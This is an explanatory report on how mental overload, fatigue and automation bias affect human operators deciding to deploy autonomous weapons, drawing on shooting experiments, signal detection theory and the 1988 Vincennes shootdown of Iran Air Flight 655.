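# Operator error and mental overload in decisions to deploy autonomous weapons

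## What the operator decides and what mental overload is

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. People still choose the weapon and the place, switch it on, set the limits within which it may strike and, in many systems, watch it and can call it off. A deployment decision is any of these choices that lets the weapon attack, including the choice not to stop it. The operator is the person or crew that makes these decisions.

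Operators have limited attention and are often in a hurry. When a situation demands more than they can take in, they miss things, and the weapon may hit people nobody meant to hit. The Pentagon calls this an unintended engagement. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, cites eight possible causes listed by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. They include operator error, faulty design, poor training, bad intelligence and enemy action. An unintended engagement therefore does not prove that the operator erred, or that an operator who did err was overloaded.

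### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the Pentagon's definition, which Deveraux adopts, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2023 wording, which appears in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person can stop it.

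Diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva have worked from a similar text. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) uses the December 2025 draft, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. The wording may still change. In November 2026 states agreed to more talks and left open whether any future rules would bind them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

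A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. It may rank suspected rocket launchers by importance, but it does not fire at them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

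Many guided weapons fit neither description. A gunner picks out one tank and authorises a shot at it, and the missile steers itself to the target. Some Ukrainian drones worked in nearly this way by late 2025. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), once they had locked on to a target, they could pursue and strike it without further human involvement. Weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had not appeared by the end of that year.

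The same weapon can move between these categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages each target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends on configuration, orders and rules of engagement as much as on the machine. Official definitions give little help with such cases. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compared twelve of them and found that none specified which steps of the task pass to the machine.

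### The deployment decisions in order

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides enemy anti-aircraft missiles. Scouts last saw it in a valley of about fifty square kilometres. The crew has a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles an area in search of a target and dives into it. This one recognises radars by their emissions and can fly for two hours. Deveraux considers air-defence radars the most straightforward target for such a weapon because their signals are distinctive and finding them takes long searches deep in enemy territory.

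The crew and its commanders first choose a weapon and a place to use it. They must know what the munition can recognise and what it might mistake for a radar, how old the scouts' report is, and who else is in the valley. A civilian weather radar on the ridge would matter greatly if the munition could not tell it from a military one. For each of their fictional battlefield scenarios, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what the commander needs to know before deploying the weapon. They also vary the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians and the quality of communications. The crew may not have the authority to launch. Deveraux would let a division or joint headquarters release the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, and leave others to brigades or battalions.

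The next decision is whether to activate the weapon. A mistake made before activation usually wastes only time. If nobody can contact the weapon afterwards, activation is also the last human decision. This was true of the US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s. A ship would fire it towards an enemy vessel beyond the horizon, and on arrival the missile would switch on its radar, search and attack without human intervention. US forces never used it against an enemy. At activation, the crew needs to know whether the information it used for planning is still correct. The mobile radar may have left an hour ago, or a friendly patrol may have entered the valley.

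The operator who activates the munition also chooses its mode. Suppose it can either report a radar and wait for permission or attack at once. The operator must know which mode is on and what the munition will do in that mode if the radio link fails. A crew that wrongly believes the weapon will wait for permission has unknowingly decided to let it attack without further approval.

The crew also sets limits on area and time. Deveraux suggests a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and the types of target it may attack. To set these limits well, the operator must know how quickly the situation on the ground can change. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, an American loitering weapon, passed its tests but never entered service. Deveraux quotes Work as explaining that Pentagon leaders feared unintended engagements,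 especially as the weapon searched a wider area or for longer.

Simple arithmetic supports that fear. Suppose objects that the munition could mistake for its target appear at an even rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. A munition that searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours then encounters about *r* × *A* × *T* of them. Doubling both the area and the time quadruples the opportunities for a mistake.

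If the munition is in the mode that waits for permission, the operator now has to authorise the attack. To do so, the operator must know whether this object is the radar, what is next to it, and how long the opportunity to strike will last. In the other mode, the operator has already approved a class of objects, "radars in this valley before noon", by activating the weapon, and the munition selects the individual target without further authorisation.

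The crew monitors the munition while it searches. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the display and controls must let the operator observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. Jamming can prevent the operator from observing or directing the munition while it continues to fly.

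The operator's final decision is whether to abort the attack. To decide, the operator must notice that something is wrong and know how many seconds remain and whether the abort command will reach the weapon. The attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, so an overloaded operator can cause a death by failing to act.

### Workload, awareness and reliance on the machine

Task load is the amount of work a situation imposes, regardless of who does it. It depends on factors such as the number of munitions in the air, the radio calls to answer and the time left. Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that this work takes up. A rested, experienced operator and a new one on a second night without sleep may face the same task load but have very different mental workloads.

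If watching one munition takes fifteen seconds of attention every minute, watching three takes forty-five seconds. Watching five would take seventy-five seconds, more than the operator has, so something goes unwatched. This calculation is rough because workload also depends on difficulty and stress, and researchers have built several scales and sensors to measure it.

Overload is a workload high enough to impair performance, and underload is one low enough to do the same, as when a crew has stared at an empty valley for ninety minutes. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from people in a supervisory role. An expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for long periods, then something suddenly does, and the operator struggles to make sense of it however good the display is. An operator can go from underload to overload within a minute, so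 averaging workload over the whole shift would hide both.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is about to do. The standard account, which Puscas takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, treats these as three levels. In the valley, an operator at the first level sees a line of vehicles on the road. At the second, the operator understands that the vehicles are friendly and carry their own radar. At the third, the operator foresees that they will enter the search area before the munition's two hours are up. An operator who reaches only the second level will see no reason to abort until it is too late. High workload and frequent task switching affect situation awareness.

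In supervisory control, a person watches a system that runs itself and steps in when needed. Military writers also call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the weapon waits for a person before each attack, and "out of the loop", where nobody can intervene after activation. Deveraux objects that these labels describe only the last moments of a strike, since a human chose the mission, the area and the time in every case. The objection is fair as an account of responsibility, but the last moments matter a good deal for the study of workload because the operator has the least time then and cannot postpone the work.

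Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Trusting a reliable display is sensible when nothing contradicts it, but an operator shows automation bias if they have just heard over the radio that friendly vehicles are in the valley and still let the attack continue because the screen shows no warning. This can happen to someone with plenty of time, so it differs from overload, although the two may occur together. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), an engineering paper on dividing work between people and software, likewise lists workload, fatigue and trust as separate influences on how well the pair performs.

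### The missing research on field operators

Little research has examined how operators in the field decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons. *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison, 2025) is a scoping review, a survey that maps the existing research on a question. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison searched mainly in the databases Scopus, ProQuest and Web of Science for work on the factors that affect these decisions. Of the 642 publications they screened, none directly examined how field operators make them. Most dealt with the governance, design and development of the weapons.

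Shekh and colleagues then used a socio-technical framework, which treats people, equipment and organisation as parts of one system, to sort the gaps into five groups:

- organisational culture
- training
- system characteristics
- human factors
- operational demands

Several of the listed factors affect mental workload, so a study of overload needs to cover more than the operator's mind. Operational demands set much of the task load, while training and human factors help determine how much of it an operator can handle. A badly designed display, which is a system characteristic, adds to the load.

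The count may miss classified or unpublished studies held by armed forces, because no academic database lists them. Still, *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on the people who will use these weapons, reports that research on the moral and psychological effects on users is also sparse. One likely reason is a lack of people to study, since few armed forces have fielded hunting munitions of the kind in the example and an experimenter cannot give volunteers a live weapon to use in a real valley.

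### What similar tasks can and cannot show

The evidence therefore has to come from people who do similar work. Research on other uncrewed vehicles has done the same. The review *What factors may influence decision making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* used studies of human–machine teams to make design recommendations for autonomous ships, and applied its model to an uncrewed aircraft accident.

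Three kinds of work most closely resemble the operator's role in deploying an autonomous weapon. Crews of highly automated air-defence systems choose modes, monitor, and sometimes have only seconds to stop an attack. Laboratory volunteers command several simulated vehicles at once, so experimenters can raise the task load step by step. Officers who approve targets proposed by software do something very like authorisation. These kinds of work are less similar to the earlier decisions about where and for how long the weapon may operate. An air-defence battery waits for aircraft to come to it, and an experimenter usually fixes the mission beforehand, so studying either shows little about how a tired crew would set those limits.

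The direction of an effect carries over best from other systems to autonomous weapons. Attention and memory belong to the person, so someone who loses track of a sixth radar contact will probably lose track of a sixth munition too. Puscas reasons similarly. She notes that most research concerns older, more predictable automation, but that users often cannot see where automation ends and autonomy begins, and may face very similar problems with both.

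Numbers measured in one setting transfer poorly to another. An error rate from a simulator, or the number of vehicles at which volunteers begin to fail, depends on the display, the task and the people tested. The pressures also differ. An air-defence crew that holds its fire may die as a result, whereas the crew over the valley would usually lose only a target, so the two crews could tend towards opposite mistakes under the same workload.

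Evidence from decision-support systems applies only partly to supervised autonomous weapons. A decision-support system's mistake does harm when a person wrongly approves it, whereas a supervised weapon's mistake does harm when a person fails to object. Overload might make people approve too readily or intervene too slowly, but experiments on approval measure only the first effect.

Experiments run in calm conditions can also mislead. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, participants decided whether to shoot, with or without help from image-recognition software. The software had no significant influence on their choices, but the researchers confined that result to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own senses. An overloaded operator is not in that kind of situation. In real shootdowns the pressure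 on the crew is genuine, but investigators have to reconstruct the workload afterwards and cannot observe what the same crew would have done with less to handle.

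## How overload changes judgement

When demands exceed an operator's capacity, unfinished work piles up. Suppose an operator receives a radio message every ten seconds and needs twelve seconds to understand and answer each one. The operator falls two seconds further behind with every message. After five minutes the delay is one minute, and the operator may answer a warning about friendly vehicles too late even though it arrived in time.

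In practice, operators don't work through such a queue in order. They drop some of the work, and the harm depends on what they drop.

### From too much work to a wrong decision

An overloaded operator usually begins by attending to fewer cues, which psychologists call attention narrowing. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos et al., 2026) explains that human perception has stages that can process only a limited amount at once. People therefore have to select what they attend to. Narrowing is often sensible. An operator watching the munition closest to its target will usually lose nothing by ignoring the fuel levels of the others. Narrowing is dangerous when the operator ignores the one cue that should change the decision.

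Spoken warnings are easy to miss in this way. Burke (2007), in *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance*, tested something similar with students in a rifle simulator. Three figures appeared on a screen for three seconds. Friends carried M-16s, and on half the trials one of the figures was an enemy with an AK-47. On half the trials the students also heard a unit number and a location through headphones, and pressed a button to show whether the pair matched one they had memorised. Their answers were significantly less accurate when an enemy was on the screen. Burke suggests that under the heaviest load they may have stopped attending to the messages and concentrated on shooting. A wrong answer could also mean that a student heard the message but had forgotten the memorised pair, so the experiment does not prove that anyone failed to hear.

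People also lose information from working memory, which holds a small number of facts while they use them. In *Predicting Cognitive Load and Operational Performance in a Simulated Marksmanship Task* (Rao, Smalt and colleagues, 2020), eight people shot at moving red targets in a virtual desert and memorised the digits on them. They then walked on a treadmill for eight seconds and recited the digits in order. They were less accurate with six digits than with three, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the string. An operator may well have to remember a six-digit map reference, which locates a vehicle to within a hundred metres, while doing something else.

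Next, the operator keeps the first explanation that seemed to fit. To reconsider a belief that some vehicles are hostile, the operator must recall the evidence for it, hold a rival explanation in mind and compare the two. This takes working memory, which is already full, so the operator interprets new reports in light of the old belief. Shoot/don't-shoot experiments cannot show this effect because each target requires a new decision, with no earlier belief to revise.

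Overloaded crews also skip checks, such as asking a neighbouring unit where its patrols are. Asking takes a minute and usually confirms what the crew already thinks, so it is easy to skip. Idesis and colleagues note that a long run of choices makes people more likely to settle for poor ways of deciding. If software offers an answer, crews can accept it instead of checking, and experiments on following machine advice measure how often people accept it when they shouldn't.

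These losses can occur in any order, and one can cause another. An operator who missed a warning lacks evidence against the first explanation, and one who feels sure of that explanation sees little reason to check it.

### Tasks that compete and tasks that do not

Some pairs of tasks are much harder to combine than others. According to multiple-resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, this is because people have several separate supplies of mental capacity. The supplies differ by sense (sight or hearing), by material (words or positions in space) and by stage (taking in information or responding to it). Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same supply. An operator tracking munitions on a map should therefore cope better with a spoken warning than with a text message on an adjacent screen, since reading the message means looking away from the map.

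*Real Life Does Not Always Get in the Way* (Smith, Edgar and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that fits the theory. Thirty-five students did a version of the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a laboratory test in which digits flash up about once a second and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. They did the task both on its own and while listening to a five-minute story about a building fire that they would have to remember. They wrongly pressed for 15% of the 3s when doing only the task and for 18% when also listening. Their scores on 24 questions about the story fell from 18.1 when they only listened to 17.2 when they did both. Neither difference was statistically significant. The theory predicts little interference because watching digits uses sight and position, while following a story uses hearing and words. The task was also fairly easy, because the 3 always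 appeared to one side of the screen and the other digits in the centre.

An earlier experiment fits the theory less well. Smith and colleagues report that Head and Helton, in 2014, combined the same kind of task with a spoken list of unrelated words and found significantly more wrongful responses. Under the theory, the list should have interfered as little as a story, because both use hearing and language. Smith and colleagues suggest that people have to keep deliberately rehearsing a list but can follow a story with less effort. This explanation implies that tasks of every kind share some general capacity. Burke describes a long dispute among memory researchers over whether there is one pool of resources or several.

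Burke's headphone result can be read as evidence against the theory or as consistent with it. The students handled spoken messages worse when they also had a visual task, which looks like interference between separate supplies. But they answered the messages with buttons mounted on the rifle they were aiming, so the two tasks may have competed for the hands. The theory is useful for deciding how to deliver a warning, but less useful as a scientific claim if its defenders can always explain a result afterwards by finding a supply that the tasks did or did not share.

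### The inverted-U relation

According to the inverted-U relation, performance rises with workload, peaks and then falls. Longo (2018), in *Experienced mental workload, perception of usability, their interaction and impact*, describes frustration, annoyance and slower reactions when workload is low, and confusion and mistakes when it is high. The best-known precursor of the curve is a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, in which mice learned a difficult task fastest with electric shocks of moderate strength. Later psychologists turned this finding into a general rule about arousal, the body's state of alertness, and others applied the same curve to workload.

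The curve may also explain why the fire story did so little damage. Smith and colleagues propose that the extra work may have made the students alert enough to offset the distraction. The students rated the combined task as more mentally demanding than the digits alone (75 against 66 out of 100) but less frustrating (46 against 57), as one would expect if the digits alone were dull.

The curve relating arousal to performance could not predict how added work would affect an operator, because nobody knew beforehand where the peak was. Any result could be explained afterwards: the operator must have been left of the peak if added work helped, right of it if added work hurt, and near it if added work made no difference. Applying the curve to workload is also doubtful, since a crew can be frightened and have nothing to do.

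Performance can also stay level while workload climbs, because people try harder. Burke's students reported more mental effort as the number of unit-and-location pairs rose from none to two to four, but their shooting accuracy did not change significantly. A commander who judges a crew by its results could miss the strain until the crew cannot try any harder. The curve also leaves out time. Burke found very little research on sudden jumps from low to extreme demand, and vigilance fades only gradually during long quiet watches.

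### Telling friend from foe and being ready to fire

An overloaded operator who attacks more friendly forces may have become worse at telling them from enemies, or more willing to attack. Signal detection theory separates these two changes.

The theory represents the operator's impression of how hostile a contact is, based on its speed, course, signals and so on, as a single number. Impressions of friends follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of foes follow one centred on a higher number, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance *d′* is the operator's sensitivity, the ability to tell friends from foes. The operator attacks whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

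Researchers work backwards from the errors to these two quantities. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, which used a computerised shooting task, gives the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of foes the person shoots, *F* is the share of friends they shoot, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The number *c* is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, and it is negative for someone more willing to fire.

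An operator with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion midway, at 1, will attack any friend that looks more than one standard deviation more hostile than the average friend, which is about 16% of friends. By symmetry, about 16% of foes will look too harmless to attack. If overload cuts *d′* to 1, the midpoint moves to 0.5, only half a standard deviation from each average, and both error rates rise to about 31%.

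An operator who fears missing a threat can lower the criterion from 0.5 to 0. The share of missed foes then falls back to 16%, but the operator attacks half of all friends. Raising the criterion to 1 reduces attacks on friends to 16%, but the operator then misses half of all foes. Moving the criterion trades one error for the other, so it cannot return both error rates to 16%.

If friends and foes are equally common and a miss is twice as bad as a false attack, the criterion that minimises expected harm is *d′*/2 − 0.69/*d′*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Halving *d′* therefore doubles the criterion's distance from the midpoint, *d′*/2, even if the operator's fear of a miss is unchanged.

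| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion | Friends attacked | Foes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Midway, at 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | Midway, at 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | Lowered to 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | Raised to 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | Least costly if a miss is twice as bad, at 0.65 | 26% | 9% |
| 1 | Least costly if a miss is twice as bad, at −0.19 | 58% | 12% |

In the last two rows, overload raises missed threats by only three percentage points but more than doubles attacks on friends. A crew that fears for its own life and adjusts sensibly to seeing less clearly will put most of the added risk on its own side. This assumes that the crew knows its judgement has worsened, which overloaded people may not. It also assumes equal numbers of friends and foes. Where friends greatly outnumber foes, the best criterion is higher, but most attacks can still hit friends even when the error rate is low.

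### Failures to withhold fire

A person may also recognise someone on their own side, decide not to shoot and shoot anyway, because their finger is already moving. When Wilson, Head and Helton wrote *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (2013), they knew of no earlier study of whether this causes friendly fire. Earlier explanations of friendly fire had focused on poor visibility, bad communication and lost situation awareness.

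In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) sent students with infrared guns through the rooms of a building where research assistants were waiting. Assistants wearing hats were foes and those without hats were friends, and all of them pointed guns at the students. Among the seven students in the analysis, the rate of shots at friends was 3.6% when foes made up 11% of the people they met, 4.8% when foes made up half, and 23.5% when foes made up 89%.

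In the second experiment, 13 students stood in a hallway and watched a doorway, where a masked assistant appeared every four seconds, wearing a cap backwards as a foe or forwards as a friend. The students shot 32.7% of friends when foes were common and 1.2% when foes were rare. They also fired faster when foes were common, after about 1.11 seconds instead of 1.25. Those who fired fastest tended to make the most errors (a correlation of −0.64). Wilson and colleagues conclude that repeated firing had become a routine that the students could not always interrupt in time.

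Applying the formulas above to the group averages gives a *d′* of about 4.5 when foes were rare and 3.0 when they were common, while *c* fell from about 0 to −1.0. These figures are imprecise because the students almost never failed to shoot a foe. The change in *c* suggests that they became readier to fire when foes were common. The drop in *d′* may reflect a failure to stop themselves from firing rather than a poorer ability to tell friend from foe. The caps were no harder to read when foes were common, and the data do not distinguish a shooter who misjudged the target from one who failed to stop.

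Psychologists disagree about what causes this kind of error. Some think attention drifts, so that the person responds without having registered what is there. In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) instead favour the view that people set too lenient a standard for responding (the "criterion" in signal detection theory). William Helton is an author of both this paper and the friendly-fire experiments, so they are not fully independent support for each other.

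*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* linked shots at civilians to response inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, and found no link with having an "itchy trigger finger". Training this ability reduced such shots. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, a randomised trial of online training in the same ability, found only limited evidence that the benefit carried over to other tasks. Armed forces should therefore be cautious about relying on computer exercises to prevent friendly fire.

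Neither of Wilson and colleagues' experiments deliberately varied workload. The students in the hallway rated their workload higher when foes were common, at 60 out of 100 compared with 55, but the change in the proportion of foes is the more likely cause of such a large rise in errors.

### Added load, fatigue and time pressure

Experiments that did add mental work have given mixed results. Smith and colleagues contrast two in which people had to remember the same spoken word list. In Munnik and colleagues' 2020 shoot/don't-shoot simulation, people remembering the list responded more slowly and missed more threats, but did not shoot more non-threats. In Head and Helton's 2014 experiment, the list increased both kinds of error but did not significantly change response speed.

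By the formulas above, sensitivity fell in both experiments, since more misses with the same number of false attacks also means a smaller *d′*. Load moved the criterion towards caution in Munnik and colleagues' simulation. Head and Helton's participants may have become worse at judging or at stopping a response, and the error counts do not show which. These results and the null result for the fire story are moderate evidence that a demanding second task weakens discrimination, but no evidence that load by itself makes people more ready to fire.

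Time pressure had a clearer effect in Burke's second experiment, with officer cadets. Black pop-up targets represented enemies and green ones friends, and each stayed visible for one, three, five or seven seconds. The cadets also watched simulated drone pictures for vehicles and soldiers. The time targets stayed visible strongly affected the share of enemies the cadets hit. Whether a target appeared in the drone pictures made no significant difference, and neither did playing a demanding video game for half an hour beforehand. Burke's accuracy score counted only hits on enemies, so it cannot show whether the cadets shot more friends. Hitting a target in one second also depends partly on aim.

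The best evidence from trained soldiers concerns fatigue. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017) reports a live-fire test of 20 American infantrymen. Each man shot on two days, once after 49 minutes of the digit task and once after watching a documentary about trains for the same time. The targets were silhouettes that popped up for six-tenths of a second at 25, 50 or 100 metres. White lines on each silhouette showed whether to shoot it, and he was meant to shoot 80% of them.

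The soldiers' rate of wrongful shots was 32% after the documentary and 48% after the digit task. Their aim, their speed and the share of proper targets they failed to shoot at did not change significantly. An instructor who checked only their aim would have missed the increase in wrongful shots. The soldiers' own ratings would not have revealed it either, because they did not rate the shooting as significantly harder when they were tired.

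The group averages correspond to a fall in *d′* from about 2.0 to 1.5 and a shift in *c* from about −0.5 to −0.7. Head and colleagues also counted shots fired between targets as wrongful, so these estimates are rough. They attribute the errors to a failure to stop, because the quickest shooters made the most wrongful shots after the digit task, with no significant link after the documentary. The argument is plausible but not strong. With 20 men, only one of two correlations may reach significance even when they don't really differ. The digit task also gave the soldiers 49 minutes of practice at responding quickly to nearly everything, which may have harmed their performance as much as the fatigue did.

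Fatigue differs from overload. The soldiers did their hard mental work before they picked up the rifle, while an overloaded operator has too much to do at the moment of decision. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, a US Army report, point out that most experiments study fatigue and overload separately and that the two can affect the body in opposite ways. Pupils tend to narrow with fatigue and widen under high workload. An operator on a second night without sleep may well face fatigue and overload at once.

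If an autonomous weapon needs permission to attack, an operator who has approved forty genuine radars in a row is in much the same position as the students in the hallway, and may press "approve" on the forty-first target before noticing that it is a weather station. If the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, the greater danger is that the operator will respond too late or not at all, as participants did when they let foes escape in the shooting experiments.

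## The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. They were fighting gunboats at the same time, and psychologists have often used the case to illustrate how stress and overload lead to a fatal decision. It is less certain that overload explains the decision, because the ship's displays, the organisation of its crew and the captain's earlier choices are competing explanations.

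Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Most of the evidence comes from his report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and from the comments that senior officers attached to it.

### Aegis and the combat information centre

Aegis is a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It can follow several hundred ships and aircraft at once, giving each a track number, and can automate much of the sequence from tracking to firing. But it could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so people had to identify each aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes then had to authorise the attack, and if he had done nothing, the ship would not have fired its missiles.

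The crew worked in the combat information centre, where Captain Will Rogers sat before four large screens that showed the position, course and speed of each track. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, so someone had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a small display on a console.

Several people stood between the radar and the captain:

- The identification supervisor checked transponder signals and airline timetables.
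- The tactical information coordinator reported on aircraft over an internal voice circuit.
- The air-warfare coordinator worked through the steps for launching missiles.
- The tactical action officer ran the fight with the gunboats and directed the ship's movements.
- An air-warfare adviser sat beside Rogers, summarised the air threat and recommended what to do.

Rogers had changed this arrangement before reaching the Gulf. He moved his most trusted air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters in Bahrain by radio. The air-warfare coordinator, who would normally have assessed the threat, became little more than a console operator. The coordinator on 3 July had learned the job by doing it.

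### Seven minutes

The Vincennes opened fire on boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard at 06:43 GMT. At 06:47 its radar detected Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport 47 nautical miles (87 km) away that airliners shared with fighters. An operator labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

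The ship began radio warnings at 06:49. The airliner's pilot never answered, and Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. At 06:50 the supervisor reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and others began calling the aircraft an F-14. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The tactical action officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

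Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. At 06:51 his adviser told headquarters that the ship would attack at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. This gained him more than a minute. As the range closed, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end the coordinator was reportedly yelling. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner at 06:54:43.

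### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The ship's computers stored the radar data and many of the buttons that operators pressed. Analysts later compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

| | Recorded data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rose throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the time of firing | About 385 knots | About 445–450 knots |
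| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, which civil aircraft may use | Mode II, code 1100, a military signal, as well as Mode III, code 6675 |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Turning into an attack position |

The false transponder report probably resulted from how the supervisor used the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder and displays the reply. His indicator accepted replies only from an area he chose, and this area did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew away. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. Weather conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

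The false descent is less well explained. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that five people at separate consoles described the aircraft as descending. Aegis did not record the internal voice circuits, so investigators had to rely on memory to establish who first reported a descent and when.

Some of those memories were certainly wrong. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six nautical miles. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. He apparently remembered a reading from after the attack as one from before it.

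One of the two errors, believing a misleading transponder reading, looks like automation bias. In the other, the crew believed one another about the aircraft's altitude even though the system's reading was correct.

### How much the crew had to handle

During the seven minutes, the captain and his crew had to deal with:

- at least two groups of fast gunboats
- a jammed gun, and sharp turns to keep the other one aimed
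- their own helicopter, which the gunboats had fired at earlier
- an Iranian patrol aircraft that might have been guiding an attacker
- two other American warships, the Elmer Montgomery and the Sides, which Rogers had to direct
- warnings on two radio frequencies and reports to headquarters
- an internal voice circuit so busy that the crew had to switch to another

Rogers gave most of his attention to the gunboats, which Fogarty called the "wolf closest to the sled". People's attention narrows in the same way under high load in experiments, and the gunboats were a reasonable priority. Because he focused on them, Rogers learned about the aircraft almost entirely from what people told him.

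Investigators inferred the crew's mental workload from the list of tasks and from testimony, because nobody had measured it. The recorded button presses are more direct evidence of strain. While his console prompted him to select a weapon, the air-warfare coordinator pressed the wrong button five times. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar that the coordinator had not yet released. Overload could have caused these problems, but so could the coordinator's inexperience.

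The Sides offers a rough comparison because it tracked the same airliner from about 18 nautical miles away from the Vincennes and was not in the gunfight. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to the patrol plane. Two of his crew remembered identifying the airliner as a civilian flight. The comparison supports the overload explanation only weakly, because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and would have passed the Sides at a distance, so a mistake would have been less dangerous for the Sides.

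### The finding of scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". Task fixation means staying with one task or idea when another needs attention. He considered the distortion a case of scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit the events they expect.

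On this account, the tactical information coordinator accepted the F-14 report and "knew" that an attacking F-14 would ignore warnings, descend and speed up. The aircraft was already ignoring warnings, and his expectations led him to report, wrongly, that it was also descending and speeding up. The adviser passed his reports to Rogers without checking them.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A year earlier, the captain of the American frigate Stark had judged an Iraqi aircraft harmless before it hit his ship. By the time Flight 655 took off, experience had lowered the crew's criterion, in signal detection terms,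 for calling an aircraft hostile.

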